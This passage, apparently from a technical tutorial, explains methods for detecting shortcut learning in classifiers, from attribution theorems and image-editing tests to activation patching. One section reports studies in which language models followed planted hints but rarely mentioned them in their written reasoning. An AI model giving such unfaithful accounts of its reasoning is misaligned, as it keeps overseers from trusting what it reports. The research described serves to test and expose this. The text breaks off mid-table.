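A nonzero Integrated Gradients score always proves that the model responds to that feature somewhere between the baseline and the input, because otherwise all the gradients in the average would be 0. Almost every pixel of a photograph has a nonzero score, so this is of little use for singling out a shortcut.

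### Trained networks and the worst case

The main objection to the theorem is that it is a worst-case result. It takes sensitivity and specificity as their lowest values over a class of models, so a single pair of models can bring their sum down to 1. There is no particular reason to expect ordinary training to produce the function *b*.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight datasets. Their ROC curves plot the share of true responses a test detects against its false alarm rate. Random guessing follows the diagonal, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better. The paper doesn't report the areas under the curves, so it gives no single measure of how far each method was from guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues also caution against reading the theorem as a claim about every trained network.

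The planted-shortcut experiments partly support the reply. When Cardozo and colleagues trained a second classifier on Integrated Gradients maps, it was 72% to 100% accurate at recognising networks that relied on a planted cue. This does not contradict the theorem, because those networks came from two narrow groups with the same training procedure rather than from all possible networks. The second classifier had in effect learned an additional assumption about which networks were possible.

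### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define their question precisely and then answer it by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs:

1. State which changes to the input matter, and how large a change in the output would count as a response.
2. Generate many altered versions of the input within those limits.
3. Run the model on each version.
4. Answer the question from the outputs.

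This approach can distinguish the three one-feature models with a single query at 0.9, and it doesn't assume completeness or linearity. However, it needs many queries. In their analysis, it takes about 20,000 for 10 features, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. Integrated Gradients usually takes 20 to 300 gradient computations, however many features there are.

The growth is exponential because each added feature multiplies the number of possible combinations. Even if each feature can take only two values, 10 features have 1,024 combinations and 20 have more than a million. A small photograph has thousands of pixels, so nobody can rule out every combination of changes to it.

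Two narrower questions take far fewer queries to answer. One is how often the answer changes when inputs are randomly altered. The standard error of that estimate is at most 0.5/√*n* for *n* queries, or about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 queries, regardless of the number of features. The other is whether a cue the developer already suspects, such as the watermark, changes the answer. A deletion test for this takes two queries, one with the watermark and one without. Testing by repeated queries therefore takes many queries when nobody has named a cue, which is when people most want a map. The theorem shows that the map has no guarantee in that situation either.

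### Assumptions that make scores informative

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study what someone must already know about a model for its attribution scores to be useful. They start with the set of models that the person considers possible. The prediction for one input rules out some of these models, and an explanation of that prediction may rule out more. The explanation is *informative* in their sense if the remaining set is less complex than it was before the explanation.

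Complexity here means *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. To measure it, one draws random inputs, labels each +1 or −1 by coin toss, and checks how closely the best function in the set can match those labels. If the functions consistent with an explanation fit random labels as well as the original set did, the explanation has not narrowed down how the model behaves on other inputs.

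The answer depends heavily on the starting set:

| Models considered possible | Explanation | Informative? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear functions with bounded weights | Gradient | Yes, it determines the whole function |
| All differentiable functions with bounded outputs | Gradient | No |
| Functions whose gradients are bounded and cannot change quickly | Gradient | Yes |
| Decision trees of any depth | SHAP | No |
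| Decision trees of limited depth | SHAP | Yes, given enough random inputs |

The result for SHAP is more surprising than the one for gradients, because SHAP uses the model's outputs over much of the input space, while a gradient depends only on the model's behavior near one point. A SHAP score depends on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the input being explained. A very deep tree can have tiny leaves, so it can fit any number of random inputs without changing its outputs on the inputs that determine the SHAP scores. Günther and colleagues did not resolve the case of Integrated Gradients, and they note that it might differ because the method averages over a path that crosses a larger region.

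This standard is strict, and interventions fail it too. Günther and colleagues show that a *weak counterfactual*, another input that gets a different answer, is also uninformative when the set of models is rich. The untagged Ferrari is a weak counterfactual for the tagged one, yet comparing them shows that the tag changed that prediction. SHAP is also uninformative for sums of one-feature trees of unlimited depth, even though it gives each feature's exact contribution relative to its average. The standard measures how much an explanation reveals about the model's behaviour on other inputs. A developer needs that information to predict what the classifier will do on next year's photographs, but not to find out whether one prediction depended on a tag.

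Smoothness also helps explain when a complete score approximates the gradient. For a model with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, Taylor's theorem implies that the score differs from the slope at the input by at most *M*/2, where *M* is the largest curvature between the two points. If *M* is 0.2, a score of 1 means the slope is between 0.9 and 1.1. This bound does not apply to the flat-topped and peaked models because they have sharp corners.

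Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a version for many features. If a method is complete and linear, ignores features that the model ignores, and doesn't react violently to small changes in the model, then its scores stay close to the gradient multiplied by the difference between input and baseline. The error is at most

L × d × M / 2

where *L* measures how strongly the scores react to changes in the model and *d* is the number of features. A colour picture of 128 × 128 pixels has 49,152 of them, so the curvature would have to be minute for the bound to say much. Where it does apply, it is also bad news for anyone who hopes that different methods will check each other, since they will all give roughly the same scores. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest that they may also share known faults of gradient times input, such as its resemblance to an edge detector.

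Nobody has worked out how smooth a classifier must be for its explanations to be informative. Günther and colleagues point out that some accurate image classifiers have low curvature, so requiring smoothness need not make a classifier inaccurate. Their framework establishes only whether an explanation is informative, not how informative it is. They suggest that developers could also report how much an explanation varies within a stated distance of the input. A gradient with such a guarantee is informative even if the model's gradients could change quickly elsewhere.

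Other researchers add assumptions about the data. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) requires the user to supply a graph of which inputs cause which others, and routes the path from the baseline along that graph. On artificial data with known causes, its feature rankings matched the effects of real interventions best. But the model being explained was a linear regression, whose slopes are the same everywhere, so the one-feature problem could not arise. The method can also give a score to a feature the model does not use, if that feature influences one it does use. This may help a biologist looking for the gene that drives a process, but it would confuse someone who wants to know what the classifier relies on.

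### Scores over a whole dataset

The impossibility theorem concerns the scores for one input. Many users instead average the absolute SHAP scores over a dataset and drop the features with small averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a feature can affect the output even when its average is exactly 0. The paper's example is a function of two features on data points that form a ring. The SHAP score of one feature is 0 at every point of the ring, although the output clearly depends on that feature.

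The trick exploits the fact that SHAP fills in missing features by combining a value from one data point with a value from another. Many of these combinations lie off the ring, where the researchers chose the function's values so that the contributions cancelled. Such a function has to be built deliberately, so the example is more relevant to someone auditing a developer who might hide a shortcut than to a developer checking their own classifier.

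To break the links between features, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data table separately before computing the scores. They prove that a feature's score is 0 on all the resulting combinations of values exactly when the model's output does not depend on that feature there, and that a small average score means that discarding the feature has a small effect. The guarantee also covers KernelSHAP, the usual approximation, however poorly it approximates the exact scores.

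The remedy has a drawback for photographs, because shuffling the pixels separately produces pictures that look like noise. A large average could then reflect only how the classifier treats noise. A small average would still be good evidence that a fixed patch of pixels, such as the corner where a tag appears, doesn't matter.

### Correlated cues and retrained models

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, not that the scores add up to a given total.

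Suppose that source tags and hurdles nearly always appear together in the training pictures. Two training runs can then produce equally accurate classifiers, one of which relies more on the tag and the other more on the hurdle. A faithful ranking must put the tag first for one classifier and the hurdle first for the other, while a stable ranking must give the same order for both. A ranking that has to choose an order therefore cannot be both faithful and stable. The core of the proof is four lines long, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

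The contradiction disappears if the user gives up stability, which is reasonable for a developer who wants to know what one classifier relies on. But the result then applies only to that classifier. If the developer retrains it on the same pictures, the new version may rely on the other cue, so the developer has to test it again.

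## Changing the input to test what a prediction rests on

A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a source tag can edit the tag in or out of some pictures and compare the outputs. If *c* is the suspected feature, the average effect on the class score *f*(*x*) of setting *c* to a chosen value *v* is

effect(c = v) = average over inputs x of [f(x with c set to v) − f(x)]

In a deletion test, the inputs have the tag and *v* is "no tag". In an insertion test, the inputs lack the tag and *v* is "tag". If a hundred tagged horse pictures have an average horse score of 0.9, and the same pictures without their tags average 0.3, the effect of deletion is −0.6. The test compares each picture only with its own edited copy, so differences between photographs cannot distort the result.

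However, the average change can hide large effects. If adding a tag raises the score by 0.4 on half of the pictures and lowers it by 0.4 on the other half, the average change is 0 even though every score changed. It helps to also report the share of inputs whose answer changes, as Adebayo and colleagues did with their spurious score.

Researchers use several other forms of input intervention, and the results bear on different questions.

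| Intervention | What the experimenter does | What the result can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removes the cue from inputs that have it | Reliance, unless another cue makes up for the loss |
| Insertion | Adds the cue to inputs that lack it | Reliance, and whether the cue alone can produce the answer |
| Swapped background | Places the same object in a different scene | Reliance on the scene |
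| Hidden object | Covers what the classifier should recognise | Whether the rest of the input is enough for this classifier |
| Hidden object, new classifier | Trains another classifier on the covered inputs | Informativeness of the rest of the input |
| Generated counterfactual | Uses a generative model to alter the input until the answer changes | Reliance on whatever changed |
| Rebalanced test set | Tests on data in which the cue no longer goes with the label | Reliance, averaged over many inputs |

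None of these interventions can settle whether a cue is acceptable.

Swapping a photograph's background removes one scene and adds another. An experimenter might cut a duck out of a picture of a lake and paste it into a forest. If the classifier then stops recognising it as a waterbird, the cause could be the missing lake, the new trees or the cut edges around the duck. Pasting the duck onto a different lake produces the same cut edges, so comparing the classifier's outputs on the two edited pictures isolates the effect of the scene.

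### COVID-19 X-rays from other hospitals

Early in the pandemic, many researchers published classifiers that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. They often took the positive X-rays from one collection and the negative X-rays from another, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained classifiers the same way and used several kinds of evidence to find out what the classifiers had learned.

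The first dataset drew its positives from 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and its negatives from 112,120 X-rays taken at one American hospital. The second drew both from the Valencia region of Spain. The classifiers did well on new X-rays from the dataset they were trained on but lost half of their performance on the other one. This happened even to classifiers trained on the Spanish data, although its positives and negatives came from more similar sources.

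A drop in performance at a new hospital could have other causes, and the researchers tested two of them. Simpler models showed the same drop, so the network's size did not explain it. The drop also remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

The drop did not show which cues were responsible, so the researchers computed maps with a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows drawn on the images, and the image edges.

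They also trained a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator, to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the lungs as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the borders. The generator learned from the X-rays and not from the classifier, so its changes show which features are informative. To test reliance, the researchers ran the classifiers on the generated images, and the classifiers reliably switched to the opposite answer. But the generator had changed the lungs and the markers together, so this result could not show which change caused the switch.

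The researchers edited the images directly, swapping the side markers of one positive and one negative X-ray, and measured the change in the log odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the predicted probability of COVID-19. The positive X-ray's log odds fell by 5.63, and the negative one's rose by 13.85. That rise multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to raise a probability of 0.01% to 99%.

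To check whether any edit of this size would have had the same effect, they also swapped 1,000 random patches as large as the markers. They then computed

p-value = (r + 1) / (1,000 + 1)

where *r* is the number of random swaps with a larger effect than the marker swap. For the positive X-ray the p-value was 0.001, so no random swap lowered the output as much. For the negative one it was 0.005, so four random swaps raised the output more. In another test, they moved the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the positive ones. The log odds rose by 6.57, and again only four random patches did more. These are effects on single images, so they show that the cues can change a prediction but not how often they do.

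DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a test at an outside hospital can miss a shortcut. Networks could recognise the direction of the X-ray beam and the patient's sex in X-rays from new hospitals too, and the difference in patient positioning appeared in both datasets. If the way both hospitals collected their data created the same shortcut, a classifier that relies on it will pass the outside test. A large drop in performance is therefore better evidence for a shortcut than a small drop is against one.

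Excluding images that contain the cue is a simpler way to build a test set. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a drain on an X-ray means that someone has probably already made the diagnosis. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that classifiers for collapsed lungs did worse on two public collections when the researchers excluded X-rays with drains. This is consistent with reliance on the drain, but the excluded patients may also have had more severely collapsed lungs, which may be easier to diagnose even without the drain. Erasing the drain from the same X-ray would avoid this problem.

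Researchers can also check a collection for a cue without testing the classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each look for a particular cue. If such a network can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, the cue is informative about the label. The researchers found that sharpness and contrast were shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals. This method can only rule out cues that someone has built a detector for.

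### Covering the lungs and keeping the silence

Hiding the object tests whether a classifier needs it. *All I Hear is Noise* summarises an experiment in which Haynes and colleagues covered the lungs in chest X-rays. Some networks that had trained on ImageNet and then on a small COVID-19 collection performed as well as before, so they must have been getting enough information from the rest of the image. Networks that had first trained on other chest X-rays depended less on the area outside the lungs.

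A network that uses both the lungs and a marker might keep its accuracy when it loses either one, so the result does not show that the first group of networks did not use the lungs when they were visible. Covering everything except the lungs would test for this.

*All I Hear is Noise* applies a similar idea to speech recordings. Silence alone had been enough to classify the Alzheimer's recordings, so the researchers looked for the same problem in five other collections. They used a speech detector to remove the spoken parts and joined the remaining silence together. They then trained one classifier on the full recordings and another on the silence, and tested both on speakers who were not in the training data. The table gives F1 scores, weighted by class size, for classifiers that used representations from the speech model wav2vec 2.0.

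| Collection | What the classifier predicts | Full recordings | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria, a disorder of speech muscles | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Place of recording | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The evidence is uneven. Silence was clearly less useful than speech in the two Parkinson's collections. In DAIC-WOZ, 209 of the 275 participants were not depressed, so a program that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66, not far below 0.74. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so the researchers could predict only the recording location. TORGO gives the most worrying result, but it has 15 speakers, so a fifth of them is only three people.

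The speech detector may also have missed some speech. People with dysarthria can speak faintly or indistinctly, and any speech below the detector's threshold would have ended up in the "silence".

For TORGO, SHAP scores identified loudness as a cue, which depends on the microphone and the distance to the speaker. The researchers equalised the loudness of the recordings and retrained. With a standard set of 88 acoustic measurements, a classifier given only the silence scored 0.90 before this change and 0.92 after it, so loudness was not the only cue in the silence.

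As with the Alzheimer's recordings, these results show only that the silence is informative. One way to test whether a classifier trained on full recordings relies on it would be to swap the silent stretches between a patient's recording and a healthy speaker's, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers, and run the classifier on both altered recordings.

### Medical questions without the picture

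Multimodal models can answer questions about medical pictures. Deleting the picture tests whether their answers rest on it, as they should. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) applied this test to 175 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Clinicians agreed that each question needed its image, and the researchers checked that the text gave no clues. With the images, GPT-5 answered 66% correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 67% and OpenAI's o3 62%. Without the images, most models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. They may have memorised some questions or learned which diagnoses are common in such tests. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images because it often refused to answer, which is arguably the best response to a missing image.

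The wording of the request can also affect accuracy. *MIRAGE* (2026) compares two ways of removing the image from a question to GPT-5.1. The researchers either left the image out without comment or told the model that there was no image and asked it to guess. Accuracy was significantly lower in most categories when they asked for a guess. A researcher who asks for guesses to identify questions that don't need the image may therefore underestimate how many the model can answer without it.

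*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tests models by replacing every X-ray with a single image of random noise or a single photograph of a cat, then asking whether the X-ray shows a given finding. Gemma-4-26B replied "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest" 1,562 times when shown the cat. Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 87% of its correct answers with either replacement, and LLaVA-Med-7B kept all of its own.

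However, the share of correct answers that a model keeps can be misleading. A comparison model that used only the image, and so could not use clues in the question, kept 64% of its correct answers when given the cat picture, because it answered "yes" 84% of the time and "yes" was often right. Several of the multimodal models answered "no" every time and kept between 25% and 41%. With no image, Mistral-Small-4-119B answered "yes" only 1.6% of the time but kept 86% of its correct answers, so most of its correct answers with the real X-rays must also have been "no". Averaging the accuracy on "yes" questions and "no" questions would reveal this, because a model that always gives the same answer gets 50%.

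The same paired design can show why an average effect near zero may be deceptive. *JMed48k* (2026) reports on 20 multimodal models that answered Japanese medical licensing questions with and without their images. Let *p₁₀* be the share of questions a model gets right only with the image, and *p₀₁* the share it gets right only without it. The net effect of the image is

accuracy with the image − accuracy without it = p₁₀ − p₀₁

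In one comparison, removing the image changed whether the answer was right for 16.3% of the questions, but about as many answers became right as became wrong. The commercial models often lost a right answer without the image (large *p₁₀*) and rarely gained one (small *p₀₁*), as expected if they used the images well. The specialized medical models did not show this pattern, and they did no better than chance on questions whose answer options appeared only in the image. The fact that their answers changed is therefore poor evidence that they understood the images.

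In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), all but one of the models lost less accuracy without the image than without the question text. The researchers conclude that the models rely more on the text than on the image. This reliance can be legitimate, since a question may describe symptoms that a doctor would also use. A correct answer without the image is a Clever Hans prediction only if it depends on an invalid cue, such as the way the examiners phrase the right option.

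### Hints that language models follow but do not mention

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers may take this text as an explanation of the answer. Researchers can test whether it is one by adding a hint to the question. This is an insertion test with a known cue. If the model switches to the answer the hint suggests, it relied on the hint, and that reliance should appear in the written reasoning.

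Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right option was always "A". GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose "A" more often. When the user suggested a wrong answer in the prompt, the average accuracy of GPT-3.5 over 13 kinds of task fell by 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned what had biased the model.

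In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They used six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. They kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, and corrected for switches expected by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

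The intervention is better evidence than the written reasoning because it does not depend on the model's own account. The written reasoning still has some value, since a reader can test a hint that appears in it. These results are for particular models, and the rates may differ in newer ones. The researchers also chose the cue, as with a tag on a photograph, so the test does not show which cues influence answers to ordinary questions.

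### Edits that make an input unlike the training data

Editing a picture can change more than the cue. A grey square may hide the watermark, but it also adds sharp edges that may not have appeared in the training images. If the classifier's score falls, the cause could be the missing watermark or the added square.

This problem is serious for *occlusion curves*, which record the class score as researchers cover a picture's regions in order of their attribution scores, as Binder and colleagues did with blurring. With *K* regions and a class score of *sₖ* after *k* steps, the area under the curve is approximately

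area = (s₀ + s₁ + … + s_K) / (K + 1)

Suppose the class score falls from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 with one map and from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 with another. The areas are 0.375 and 0.6, so the first map was better at finding the regions whose removal lowers the score. An *insertion curve* starts with a blank or blurred picture and restores the highest-scoring regions first, so a larger area is better. But most pictures along either curve are partly destroyed, and a map could do well by choosing the regions whose removal disrupts the network most.

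Random patches of the same size, as in the X-ray experiment, control for some of this damage. Researchers can also use several kinds of filling, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the borders of aeroplane photographs. If grey, blurred and realistic fillings all lower the score by about the same amount, the filling is unlikely to be the cause.

A third approach is to remove a pattern and leave the rest of the picture alone. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, write each input as a weighted sum of patterns from a dictionary, such as stripes of different widths and angles, plus a remainder that makes the sum exact. If *dⱼ* is one pattern and *αⱼ* its weight, the effect of deleting it is

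Rⱼ = f(x) − f(x − αⱼ × dⱼ)

This can test whether a prediction rests on a texture that covers the whole picture, which a rectangular patch could not remove. The changed image may still be off-distribution if the pattern normally occurs with others.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed a more thorough remedy in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their *remove-and-retrain* test makes the edited pictures part of the training data:

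1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test picture.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each picture with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the edited training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the edited test pictures, and compare this with the result of removing the same number of pixels at random.

The new network was trained on edited pictures, so unfamiliar edits cannot explain low accuracy. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods, including the gradient and Integrated Gradients, were no better than choosing pixels at random. Only some methods that combine many noisy maps did better.

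But remove-and-retrain replaces the network whose predictions the map was supposed to explain. Suppose the original classifier recognises horses only by a source tag that appears on every horse picture, and a map correctly marks the tag. With the tags removed, the new network can learn what horses look like and reach the same accuracy. This result would suggest that the tag was unimportant, although the original classifier relied on nothing else. Remove-and-retrain measures whether the removed pixels contained information that the remaining ones lack, which is a property of the data.

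The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a map outlines the horse accurately, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a horse-shaped hole. The new network can learn to recognise this shape, so its accuracy stays high and the accurate map gets a poor score.

To detect a Clever Hans prediction, it is usually better to keep the original classifier and make the edit as realistic as possible. The developer wants to know how that classifier responds to a tag, and adding a realistic tag to a normal photograph doesn't necessarily make the image off-distribution.

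### Cues that can replace each other

A deletion test can miss a cue that the classifier uses if another cue is enough to produce the same answer. With min(1, *h* + *w*), for example, deleting the watermark from a picture that also shows a horse does not change the output. Inserting the watermark into pictures without horses would reveal its effect.

One can test two suspected cues in all four combinations, but each further cue doubles the number of versions, so this works only for a short list. Testing only versions where the cues conflict takes fewer images. If a classifier is given a horse without a tag and a car with one, its answers show which cue has more influence. The result would be hard to interpret if the classifier used a third cue that both pictures contained.

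### Finding cues that nobody has suspected

All of these tests need a candidate cue. An attribution map can supply one, and so can SpRAy, which sorts a collection of maps into groups. Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy finds such cues when the shortcut is strong and the exceptions are rare.

The researchers used five image collections and made two versions of each except the smallest. Most versions had only 1,000 pictures for training and validation. In the stronger versions, 98% of one class had the cue and 98% of the other lacked it, so only ten pictures in each class broke the pattern, eight for training and two for validation. They then trained a network on each version.

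SpRAy found the exceptions almost perfectly when the cue was the brightness of the background. It did much worse with a watermark, which appeared on every face but was usually bolder on the smiling ones. Of the 30 pictures it put in the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, only 20% belonged there. For four of the nine versions, the researchers could not get usable groups. With pictures of tissue samples, SpRAy grouped some by a black bar that covered part of the image, not by the difference in colour between hospitals. With photographs of blond and dark-haired people, the groups often followed the background colour when the planted cue was the person's sex.

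Automatic sorting almost never worked, so the researchers usually drew the groups by hand on a plot. They knew which cue to look for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reproduced their results.

Generated images can also reveal a cue. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) notes that attribution maps can miss a classifier's sensitivity to colour or to the size of an object, and cannot highlight a feature that is absent from the image. The paper's method searches for a small edit to an image that changes the classifier's prediction.

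An unrestricted search would usually find an *adversarial example*, a picture with changes too faint to see that flip the answer without showing what the classifier relies on. The method therefore uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, to keep the changed picture similar to real ones. A smile classifier that switches to "smiling" when the mouth changes is using a valid feature, but if it switches when the watermark becomes bolder, the changed picture shows that it is using a shortcut.

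A *teacher*, who can be a person with knowledge of the subject, then compares the original with the changed picture. The teacher only has to decide whether the person is now smiling, and doesn't need to have suspected the watermark. If the person is not smiling, the changed picture goes into the training data with its original label, and the researchers train the classifier further. They track its progress with

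feedback accuracy = changed pictures the teacher accepts / all changed pictures

If a classifier relies entirely on the watermark, nearly all the changes will be to the watermark, and the feedback accuracy will be close to 0.

Delzer and Bender compared this method with four other ways of correcting a classifier. They divided the test pictures into four groups, by class and by whether the cue was present, and averaged the accuracy over the groups. A classifier that relies only on the cue gets about 50% by this measure. The table shows the results for the stronger version of each collection and for the small collection of ovarian follicle pictures.

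| Task and cue | Validation accuracy before correction | Group average on test pictures before correction | Group average after training on generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; brightness of the background | 97.5% | 51.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; boldness of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; the person's sex | 92.0% | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; colour from the hospital's equipment | 99.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% |
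| Growth stage of a follicle; its size | 89.3% | 72.5% | 83.9% |

The tissue classifier looked nearly perfect in validation but did little better than guessing on the balanced test pictures. The researchers could detect this because they knew the cue and had made the four groups equally large.

Training on generated pictures gave the best group average in six of the nine versions and the second best in two others. But on the weaker version of the tissue collection, the group average stayed at 75.4%, while a much simpler method, which retrains only the last layer on a balanced selection of pictures, raised it to 81.8%. The researchers, who were not pathologists, thought the generated pictures looked plausible and could not find out why the method did worse here.

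The comparison also favoured the method in some respects. The human teacher was replaced by a network trained on balanced data, which had never learned the shortcut. Most of the other methods instead received correct labels for the cue, which a developer wouldn't normally have either. Both researchers had co-written the 2025 paper that proposed the method.

The very small number of exceptions made the results less reliable. With two validation pictures in a rare group, that group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one lucky answer can make a poor correction look like the best. Some methods had many settings, which made such luck more likely. Collecting a few dozen more exceptions might therefore help a developer more than trying another correction method, but the developer would first have to know what counts as an exception.

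## Changing the model's internal activations

Removing a person's gender from a biography is much harder than removing a tag from a photograph. Replacing "she" with "he" leaves clues such as the first name, the women's college and the maternity leave, and removing them all produces a different text. A watermark across a cardboard box is also hard to remove, because the editor has to invent the cardboard behind it.

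An experimenter can instead leave the input unchanged and edit the network's activations. Later layers receive only the activations of earlier ones, so someone who knows which activations carry the watermark can remove it from the computation.

### Ablation, steering and activation patching

The experimenter runs the network up to a chosen layer, overwrites one or more activations, and lets the remaining layers compute the output as usual. The new value can come from three places:

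- *Ablation* sets the activation to zero (zero ablation) or to its average over many inputs (mean ablation).
- *Steering* adds a chosen amount to the activation, to strengthen or weaken whatever it represents.
- *Activation patching* replaces the activation with the value it takes on another input.

Patching needs a pair of inputs that differ in the feature of interest. For example, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses "The teacher" and "The teachers", which take different verb forms.

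1. Run the language model on "The teachers" and save the activation *a* of one unit.
2. Run the model on "The teacher", but put the saved value in place of that unit's own.
3. Measure how much the output moves towards "are" and away from "is".

If *m* is the quantity of interest, here log P("are") − log P("is"), the effect of the patch is

effect = m(first input, with a set to its value on the second input) − m(first input)

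A large effect means that this unit passes on information about whether the noun is plural.

The result of changing an activation depends on the new value. For example, a classifier's horse score might be 2*A* + 3*W*, where unit *A* responds to horses, unit *W* responds to watermarks, and both equal 1 for a certain photograph.

| Change to W | New value of W | Horse score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
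| None | 1 | 5 | |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 2 | −3 |
| Mean ablation, if W averages 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.2 | −1.8 |
| Patching from a photograph without a watermark, where W is 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.6 | −2.4 |
| Steering by +0.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | +1.5 |

Three of these changes are meant to remove the watermark, and each has a different effect. Mean ablation removes the least because the average includes photographs with the watermark. Patching comes closest to a deletion test because it gives the unit the value it would have without a watermark.

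### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Exact patching takes a separate run of the network for each activation, and a large network has millions. *Attribution patching* estimates the effects of all the patches at once from the gradient:

estimated effect = ∂m/∂a (on the first input) × (a on the second input − a on the first input)

Attribution patching takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. Its formula is the same as gradient times input, except that the feature is an internal activation and the baseline is that activation's value on another input. Setting the baseline to zero estimates the effect of ablating the activation.

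The estimate therefore has the same weakness as gradient times input. Suppose the output is ReLU(*a* − 1), and *a* is 0 on the first input and 3 on the second. The patch raises the output from 0 to 2, but the gradient at *a* = 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Marks and colleagues found that the estimates were accurate for most parts of Pythia-70M, a small language model, but too low in its earliest layers.

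To correct this, they averaged the gradient at ten points between the two values, as Integrated Gradients does. In the example, seven of the ten points lie where the slope is 1, so the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, close to the true 2. This version takes more computation, because it needs ten gradients and the program can't process two activations together if one feeds into the other.

Researchers often use such estimates to choose which activations to patch. An overestimate then only wastes a run, but an underestimate can leave a shortcut untested.

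### Single channels in an image classifier

In a convolutional network, the natural unit to change is a *channel*, meaning one pattern detector and its feature map. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, adapted LRP to explain channels separately. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) passes relevance back from the class score as usual, but at a chosen layer it keeps the relevance of one channel and discards the rest:

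Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ × (1 if unit j belongs to the channel, otherwise 0)

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) produces a heatmap for a single channel. Researchers infer what the channel detects from the images in which it gets the most relevance. CRP changes only the backward pass, so it is still an attribution method, but it identifies channels that an experimenter can then switch off.

The researchers tried this on an ImageNet photograph of a safe with a watermark across the middle. The ordinary LRP map of a VGG-16 network highlighted the band containing the watermark. They ranked the channels of a late layer by their relevance in that band, set the top 20 to zero one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its four most likely classes. They concluded that the watermark channels contributed to the prediction but did not determine it, since the network could still recognise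 the safe from other features. In another example in the paper, the prediction depended strongly on such a cue.

This test used only one photograph and could be wrong in either direction. The 20 channels may also respond to other white lines, such as the markings on the safe's dial, so a collapse in confidence would not have proved that the watermark mattered. Channels outside the top 20 may have responded to the watermark too, so the network could have kept using it.

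The researchers also used CRP to trace the cue to other classes. One of the watermark channels, number 361, had high relevance for whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. ImageNet pictures of all these classes had similar watermarks, many of them faint and easy to miss. But the network also used channel 361 to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting the channel would remove a shortcut for some classes and a valid feature for others.

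Naming a channel takes care because the label can depend on which images are examined. The images that activated the watermark channels most strongly suggested that they detected white strokes, while the images in which the channels had the most relevance suggested that the network used them for written characters.

An active channel may also count against the predicted class. The researchers examined four channels that responded to buttons. On a photograph of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons received positive relevance and the one for keyboard keys received negative relevance, although all were active. On a photograph of a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. So the presence of a watermark in a layer's activations doesn't show that the network uses it as evidence for the class.

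Achtibat and colleagues tested whether people could use these explanations to tell when a model relies on a cue. They trained one classifier to rely on a thick black border and another to ignore it, and asked participants whether the border had affected a prediction. The table shows how often the participants were right.

| Explanation | Border affected the prediction | Border did not affect it |
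|---|---|---|
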